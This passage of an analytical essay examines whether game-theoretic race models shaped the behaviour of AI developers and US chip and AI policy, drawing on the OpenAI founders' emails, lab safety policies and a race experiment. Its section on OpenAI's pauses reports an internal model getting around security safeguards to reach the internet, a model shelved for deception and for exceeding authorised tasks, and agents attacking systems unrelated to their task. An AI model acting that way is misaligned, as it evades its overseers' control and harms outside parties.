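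This weakens the claim that the model permanently changed how people price options. But it also fits MacKenzie's account of the skew, because a flat line looks less like the market's natural state if traders departed from it in both the 1870s and the 2000s. The 1870s sample includes the financial crisis of 1873, so a recent crash might explain the skew in both periods. Mixon also reports Rubinstein's finding that the line still had some slope in the late 1970s and that the slope changed direction over time.

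The overall level of option prices did fall. For a share with an actual volatility of 30 percent, Mixon estimates that the implied volatility of a one-month option fell from 54 percent in the 1870s to 36 percent in modern markets. If the share price and strike price were both $100, the option would have cost about $6.20 in the 1870s and $4.10 in the 2000s, compared with $3.45 if implied and actual volatility were equal.

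Mixon found that implied volatility moved much closer to actual volatility as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, and he attributes most of this change to the exchange. The timing supports his view, because MacKenzie names only two participants who were ready to use the model at about that time. The model could still have helped narrow the remaining gap, but it appeared within weeks of the exchange, so we cannot separate their effects by dates alone.

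Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. Brisset is right, and MacKenzie agrees, that using the model did not make share prices behave as it assumed. But MacKenzie's Barnesian claim is mainly about option prices, which could move towards the model's values for a decade even though the model was wrong about shares. The crash therefore refutes only the stronger claim that share prices also came to behave as the model assumed.

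The evidence moderately supports a limited Barnesian effect, in which trading with the model helped flatten differences across strike prices between the mid-1970s and 1987. Mixon's evidence suggests that the model contributed less to the fall in the overall level of prices.

### What a test of strategic behaviour would need

To test whether behaviour has come to match a strategic model, researchers would need a record of behaviour before the model existed, the date people began using it, a precise prediction that rival explanations do not share, and a comparable group that never encountered the model. Even option pricing meets these conditions only partly, and the main strategic models meet them far less well.

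| Requirement | Option pricing | Nuclear deterrence | AI races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier behaviour | Some prices from before 1973 | Very little, because theories followed soon after the first weapons | Very little, because most competition over advanced AI came after the first race models |
| Date of spread | Spring 1973 | Gradual and partly secret | Gradual, through papers and conversation |
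| Distinctive prediction | Equal implied volatility at every strike price | Leaders avoid attacking, which ordinary fear would also explain | Developers cut safety when rivals are close, which commercial competition would also explain |
| Group that never met the model | Only traders in earlier periods | Almost none among nuclear powers | Almost none among leading developers |

Assured destruction gives deterrence theory a more precise prediction, that a government will stop adding weapons once it can inflict the required damage even after absorbing a first strike. The limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles seems to match that prediction, but McNamara's later plan to add warheads does not. A researcher would therefore have to decide whether to count missiles or warheads before looking at the numbers.

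The Soviet Union cannot serve as a comparison group that didn't know the theory, because its planners knew McNamara's ideas. There is also far less data than the two years of Chicago price quotations Rubinstein had, because only a handful of governments have ever had nuclear weapons.

Race models are also hard to test against real behaviour. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts precisely how far the leading team will cut its safety, but outsiders can't reliably measure a real company's lead or how much it minds losing. And if developers took the paper's advice to cooperate, they would behave less like the racers in the model, an effect called counterperformativity. So if behaviour doesn't come to match the model, the model may have had no influence or a great deal.

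In finance, the organisation that guarantees American exchange-traded options sought this effect deliberately. After 1987, it adopted a model that treats extreme price movements as fairly likely, hoping that doing so would make such disasters less likely. According to MacKenzie, one advantage of the model was that it would avoid sudden demands for much larger deposits, which could make a crisis worse.

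### Racing without being taught to

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, partly tests whether people race unsafely without having learned a race model. The researchers recruited people online and paired them, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technological race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

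A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. If both players chose the safe option, each earned 1 point. If both chose the unsafe option, each earned 2, and if only one did, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. At the end, the player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, or the players split it if they tied.

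The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race could not suffer a setback.

These rules reward a little risk-taking even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safety earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. Players can notice this without having read a race model.

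Participants did often choose the unsafe option. From the second round on, they chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent version later. They had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

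The other findings come from exploratory analysis, so they are less certain. The clearest is that people tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had made one in the previous round.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, those who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe choice next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates instead suggested that those who were ahead were more likely to make another.

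The participants had also been given some reason to think in terms of a race. Fernández Domingos and Han did not teach them a model, but described a race for "technological supremacy" in the instructions and told them that faster development would bring them closer to it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives.

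Even so, the results show how people behave before anyone teaches them the theory, a record that convergence tests of strategic models usually lack. The researchers analysed a simplified game in which players choose among four rules: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. They worked out which rules would be stable, meaning that neither player could gain by switching to another. The predicted shares below follow from those rules.

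| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices if both players use a stable rule | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

The participants raced unsafely, but not in the pattern the theory predicts. The researchers got a better match by assuming that people often choose at random and respond only weakly to payoffs. A follow-up could randomly assign half the players to learn the theory before the game, and give some pairs instructions that never mention a race. If the taught players became more reckless in the 10 and 60 percent versions and safer in the 90 percent version, learning the theory would have brought their behaviour closer to its predictions. If they became more reckless in all three, that would suggest they had learned only that they were in a race.

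## Whether AI developers act on the race reasons they give

AI developers often say they have to move fast because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. They may believe this. They may also be competing for customers and investors, as most companies do, or their leaders may want the prestige of being first or control over the technology. All three motives lead to fast development, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment people raced unsafely without anyone having taught them a race model. The motives do predict different conduct in some situations:

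| Motive | When a rival falls back | When safety costs money | When no outsider is listening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in a race model | The company spends part of its lead on safety | It pays if its lead is secure, and cuts safety if a rival is close | Leaders give the same reasons as in public |
| Commercial competition | It keeps going while customers and investors reward speed | It pays if safety protects sales or keeps regulators away | Leaders talk about revenue and funding |
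| Status or control | It keeps going, because being first or in charge is the aim | It pays if its leaders keep control | Leaders talk about titles, votes and credit |

The top row follows from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team is safer the further ahead it is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has reasoned similarly. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety, but that an even match would leave it with "no options".

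### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and later sued it, accusing its leaders of turning it into a money-making business without telling him. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not settle what anyone's motives were, but the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two selections and is probably less one-sided than either, because the two sides wanted to prove opposite things.

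On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court copies in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

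Altman gave this race rationale in a private email more than six months before OpenAI's launch, so he did not invent it later to defend the company. But he wanted Musk's support and may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him. Musk had his own quarrel with Google. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports his testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting human survival first.

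Musk's own emails are better evidence of belief. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked him how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to go higher and wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He was helping to pay those salaries. (His promises were bigger than his payments, though. He had offered to cover any shortfall in a $1 billion commitment, and OPB puts his investment in the first years at $38 million.)

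Musk raised the Chinese threat after OpenAI had begun planning a for-profit structure, and it was not the main reason for the change. On July 21, 2017, he forwarded a news article about Beijing's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and an update on July 20 listed designing a for-profit one among the next tasks. The founders mainly wanted money for computers. Ilya Sutskever, who led much of the research, had written on July 12 that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage" and compared OpenAI's resources with Google's, so rivalry with Google may well have influenced the decision.

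In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with evidence for all three motives. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create a dictatorship through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But they objected that the structure Musk proposed would let him become a dictator himself. He had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the chief executive title so much, since his stated reasons had changed. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their own decisions.

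That last admission deserves the most weight because it was against their interest. Their remarks about Musk and Altman are guesses made during a negotiation. The email also shows that belief is hard to separate from the wish for control, because anyone who thinks the first company to build AGI will hold enormous power has a good reason to want to run it.

The trial testimony is weaker evidence, since it came years later from people with a stake in the result. Altman recalled that Musk insisted on complete control of the planned for-profit company and suggested that he might pass it on to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk said he was leaving the board and complained that OpenAI was not overtaking DeepMind (ABC7 News). Achiam thought Musk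 feared that another company would reach AGI first and misuse it (The American Bazaar, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers had no need to credit Musk with that motive, so this part of Achiam's account is a little more believable.

Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concludes that the case strengthened public fears that money, power and personal rivalries drive the race more than ideals do. The emails show plenty of all three. But they also show the founders giving race reasons in private, which would be unexpected if those reasons were only meant to impress the public.

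### Whether a race model was the source

Musk and Altman could both have encountered the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* before May 2015. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper, summarised its argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which both men had publicly recommended by early 2015. The claim that the model influenced them therefore passes a hoop test.

The emails add little evidence that the model influenced Altman. His argument requires only two premises, that someone will build AI and that Google is the wrong company to do it. He does not mention the model's main idea, that developers who race will cut back on safety. Founding OpenAI also added a team to the race, which in the model usually makes disaster more likely. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and the technology to belong to everyone, which partly answers this concern, but someone applying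 the model would have had to weigh those aims against the harm of adding a competitor.

A clearer case of a strategic argument reaching the founders came in January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI research away could be dangerous and sent a link to a blog post. Within an hour of receiving the message, Sutskever had explained the argument correctly: if AI suddenly became much more powerful, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help reckless people with powerful computers. He agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

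Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to *Wired* magazine saying that OpenAI gave its research away because that was best for the world, and might stop if the technology became dangerous. The reply mentioned the possible change of policy but left out recruitment. It is unclear whether the warning changed anything, since OpenAI later needed to earn money and would have had reason to keep its research secret anyway.

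### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have written down what they would do if a rival behaved well or badly:

| Document | How a rival could change the company's conduct |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | If a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and would relax this only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
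| The same policy, 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic would delay development if it judged that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

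OpenAI attached conditions to the 2025 clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The 2018 promise comes closest to Armstrong and colleagues' advice that teams merge their projects. The later clauses are closer to their model's other lesson, that the best response to a reckless rival is often to cut safety. Anthropic defended its 2026 version by arguing that if one responsible developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the change, calls this a serious argument but says it mostly exposes the limits of voluntary promises.

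Commercial competition would also produce such clauses, because they let a company keep up with its rivals. Critics can also point out that Anthropic made its firmest promise in 2023, when its models were furthest from being dangerous, and weakened it as keeping it became more expensive. Defenders reply that the promises were always meant to help bring about regulation, rather than to make one company stop alone.

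It is more informative to check whether the clauses can raise safeguards as well as lower them. A company that believes the race model should promise to raise its safeguards when rivals fall back, as well as reserving the right to lower them when rivals are reckless. The right to lower them is all a company needs if it only wants freedom to compete. OpenAI's 2025 clause only allows safeguards to be lowered, while Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a promise to use a lead for safety. That is some evidence that Anthropic believes the model, although Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead.

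OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. This clause has already had something like a test. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and winning the AI race, and OpenAI kept competing. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not yet close to AGI or did not share its values, and the clause is vague enough to allow either answer.

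### Race talk for investors and officials

AI developers also give race reasons when doing so might help them raise money. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic's leaders may have believed this, but the prediction also gave investors a strong reason to invest immediately.

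*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that technology companies use the race with China to escape regulation. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes how much some suppliers earned from the government, including a $249 million defence deal for Scale AI in 2022.

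These interests don't prove that the companies were insincere, since people can profit from something they believe. A better check is whether the policies they request follow from the belief. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would slow American developers too little to affect the outcome of the race. If that is right, a company whose main worry was China would have little reason to fight such rules. Restricting China's access to advanced chips follows more directly, because it could preserve an American lead without anyone having to cut safety. In a post describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls and says they would make cooperation with China on safety more likely. Tighter controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the request fits a commercial motive too.

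Refusing customers is stronger evidence than lobbying because it costs money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and Amodei said the following February that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. A company that believed it was in a race with China would be expected to do this. A company interested only in revenue would have kept the customers unless it expected something in return, such as goodwill in Washington or more protection against Chinese firms copying its models.

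A deal between two American rivals suggests that developers do not always act on the race reasons they give. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for computing power from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a developer with high enmity would not supply a close rival with the means to win. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX wanted the income, though Musk may not regard Anthropic as dangerous, or he may be using the money to speed up his own models.

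### OpenAI's pauses

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in early September 2026, many AI executives and researchers thought they could not safely slow down alone. Yet OpenAI did slow down alone, at least briefly. On August 18 it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The September pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

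OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

These acts show that developers can sometimes pause despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence about motives. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe would stop after such an incident, but so would a leader alarmed at losing control of his own system, or a company worried about lawsuits, regulators, and business customers who would not want a model that exceeded its instructions. The sacrifice was also limited, since the September pause lasted 11 days and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

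Moving staff may have been a greater sacrifice. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that pause a model automatically if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Security also protects a company's secrets and reputation, so a commercial motive could explain these measures.

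### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that development should slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*), while President Trump said that critics were exaggerating the dangers (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

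| 2026 | Restraint | Releases and fundraising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 11 | | News breaks that Anthropic hopes to raise $100 billion in its planned share sale, at a valuation of about $2 trillion |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | |
| September 20 – October 1 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that outside evaluators have employee-like access | |
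| November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 19 | | Anthropic's shares begin trading after a sale that raised $81 billion |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Its shares rise about 7 percent |

Critics saw self-interest in the timing. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted an analyst who thought the call could present any weakness in Anthropic's revenue growth as responsible leadership. Others told the paper that costly safety rules would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture". Global Times has an interest of its own, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but it had a fair point about spending. Anthropic had recently committed $35 billion to one computing supplier,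 $45 billion to another and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. (Those computers also serve existing customers, so buying them is not proof that a company intends to race.)

The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. In July, Amodei joined more than 1,200 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune (2026)). That was at least six weeks before the size of the share sale became news. He could still have had a commercial motive, because the *Financial Times* had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was preparing to go public. He was also under pressure from inside the industry. Days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

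The call required little of Anthropic. The company took on only one of the three steps alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside it. The others required agreement among companies and among governments. A company that believed in the race model would propose this, because a developer that slows down alone can only use up its lead, but so would a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

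The November delay was a harder test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced it as part of a wider plan, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

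*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". But in September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. The waiting period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of everyone.

The rise in the share price is weak evidence that the delay cost nothing. Amodei could not have been sure in advance that the price would rise, and Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have attracted buyers. The company had already raised its $81 billion when it announced the delay, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the delay was a sacrifice.

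Amodei's main defence is that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But if safety practices help companies hire researchers, a company that cared only about money would adopt some of them too, which weakens Amodei's own evidence of sincerity.

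Amodei's position on state laws is harder to explain by self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes both positions with approval. A company that wanted to write its own rules would probably prefer one mild federal law that overrode the states and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei's positions are still only statements about bills that Congress has not passed, but they would be expensive for his company if Congress adopted them.

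Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't, and that its version of safety is badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes in his essay that a company can get others to raise their standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully. A developer that mainly wanted to raise standards could therefore accept second place, while one that wanted revenue or prestige would resist it. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If OpenAI pulls ahead before then, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety work and its lead.

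## Whether race models moved governments' AI policy

US officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have described AI as a race with China. To find out whether race models changed what either administration did, a researcher can check, for each decision, which texts about an AI race existed at the time, whether officials had read them, and what the policy was beforehand.

Three texts are the obvious candidates, though only the first is a straightforward call to race. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be enough, and wanted the United States to build it before China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), co-written by Eric Schmidt, a former head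 of Google, also argues that superintelligence could bring such an advantage, but predicts that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to seize it. *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, in which competition with China leads an American company to neglect safety. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

| Decision | Race texts in circulation | Evidence that officials read them | Policy already in place | Rival explanation |
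| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 7, 2022: controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | None of the three, but think-tank papers and a 2021 commission report made related arguments | Strong, because several of the writers had joined Biden's staff | Restrictions on two Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC | Fear of China's armed forces |
| November 2024: a commission advises Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AI | *Situational Awareness* | Only the timing and a similar argument | Chip controls, but no government project to build AGI | The comparison was already familiar in Washington |
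| July 2025: Trump's AI Action Plan | All three | Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027* | Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January | Industry lobbying and dislike of regulation |
| September 13, 2026: Trump refuses to slow AI development, then signs the White House Accord on September 29 | All three, and a new proposal for delay from the AI Futures Project | Vance's earlier remark | The Action Plan, and some government testing of new models | Economic interests, and ties to the industry |

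The clearest apparent case of influence is a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the commission as recommending a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *不能让中国追上* (2026), a Guancha news article relaying reporting from *The Guardian*, describes the commission as adopting Aschenbrenner's logic a few months after his essay came out. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project was older than the essay. Sam Altman had used it in a 2015 email to Elon Musk. In 2017, according to Transformer, he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Even if Aschenbrenner did inspire the proposal, he influenced an advisory body's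 recommendation, which the government did not have to follow.

The chip controls and the Action Plan are more revealing, because in both cases there is evidence about what officials believed and what else they might have done.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Reasoning about an AI race reached the Biden administration more through the people it hired than through famous essays. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls. Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had proposed tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), several of these analysts and the commission's research director had joined Biden's staff.

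Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*. The National Security Council's technology staff assumed that AI's abilities would grow with the computing power used to train it, so a small restriction imposed early would have large effects later. Senior officials approved a strategy paper along these lines in the summer of 2021, and the staff had a first plan for the restrictions by the end of that year.

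This reasoning changed the aim of American policy, which had been to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips. If each generation doubles a chip's performance, a two-generation lead makes each American chip four times as powerful, but China could match an American cluster by linking four times as many older chips, if it was willing to pay for the electricity. Three weeks before the controls, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the old approach no longer worked and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible".

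Officials also had an alternative to the controls, which was to keep China dependent on American technology. The Treasury favored this because it thought China would catch up anyway and would be easier to bargain with if it still needed American chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way, and chipmakers lobbied hard against the controls. Anyone who thinks the controls would have been the same without race reasoning has to explain why the government rejected the Treasury's approach.

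Ordinary rivalry with China explains part of the American export controls. Trump's first administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, extended American controls to foreign-made goods in 2020, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines. The Wire China reports that Biden's team told its new recruits to start work on equipment controls during the presidential transition. Those controls would probably have gone ahead in some form even without the recruits. The ban on selling AI chips extended that plan, so the recruits are more likely to have influenced it.

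The public reasons for the chip export controls were mostly military. The Commerce Department's statement, quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, refers to weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls, also gave a military reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Sullivan's speech never mentions AGI. Chivvis and Hsia's interviewees said the controls were meant to help win a race to AGI, but they were speaking after ChatGPT had made AGI an everyday subject, and may have remembered a later idea as their original reason.

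Some evidence suggests they were already thinking about AGI. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a 2022 exercise in which Sullivan asked government agencies to plan for an AI arms race with China, possibly including the arrival of AGI. The account is retrospective and does not make clear whether the exercise came before the controls.

Biden's senior officials were blunter in private, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). It reports that every background conversation with them came back to China, and that they described each move as calculated to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Axios gives this as the reason for the chip controls. But this is a reporter's paraphrase from the end of Biden's term, when officials needed to defend the controls. It also exaggerates the agreement inside the government, given the Treasury's objections.

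The date of the controls had another cause. The Wire China reported that Biden had approved them early in 2022. That August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and military exercises. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

Race reasoning probably made the controls broader than they would otherwise have been, but the formal race models are much less likely to have done so. Officials believed that being first was valuable and that a lead would grow, but neither account of the decision mentions the trade-off between safety and speed at the centre of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

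### Vance, *AI 2027* and the Action Plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two months earlier, Vance had told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," a remark quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. He was referring to *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that he had read it. There is rarely evidence that a race text reached someone so senior.

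It is harder to tell what the vice president learned from *AI 2027*. In the interview, he treated a pause as conceivable if AI escaped human control, but worried that pausing might put the United States behind China. Some readers thought the scenario had failed because its warning about racing had apparently reinforced his fear of losing to China. Others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that most people took the scenario as a warning about Chinese competition rather than unsafe AI.

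In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Abiri records. The Action Plan later took much the same position, calling for fewer regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. If *AI 2027* had persuaded the administration, the plan should have put more weight on safety.

Chip sales are a further reason to doubt that the plan came from a model of a race to AGI. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he approved licences for certain advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would hardly sell its rival the main ingredient. (Brookings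 defended the sales partly on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued, which the models of 2026 have disproved.)

The sales make more sense under the White House's own definition of the race. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan says that winning means getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. By that definition, a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips is a partial American success. Krishnan had also dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction.

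This version of the race probably came from industry. The investor Marc Andreessen had urged Sullivan to consider whether the world's AI would run on "American rails", and Sullivan thought this was a fair point. In March 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). Shared wording is weak evidence, but Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm and could easily have brought the idea into the White House.

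"Race" justified restricting chips under Biden and selling them under Trump, so the word alone cannot have decided the policy. The two administrations were using different models, however. Biden's technology advisers thought the first country to reach AGI might keep its lead, while Trump's thought the race was for market share, and each group favoured the policy that its model implied. A simpler explanation for Trump's decisions is that he was bargaining. Former officials told The Wire China that he was using chip controls as leverage in trade negotiations and that, with the National Security Council severely weakened, policy depended on his whims.

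In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its scenario with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. But when asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He did accept a need for "guardrails". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that companies in the accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These measures may take developers some time, but they do not limit how fast anyone can improve a model.

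### Whether the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, calls the race for a decisive advantage through AI a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors have traced how American technology companies promoted the idea. Transformer's summary of their work starts in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors cited China when asking for more military spending on AI, and in 2024 opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist, said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

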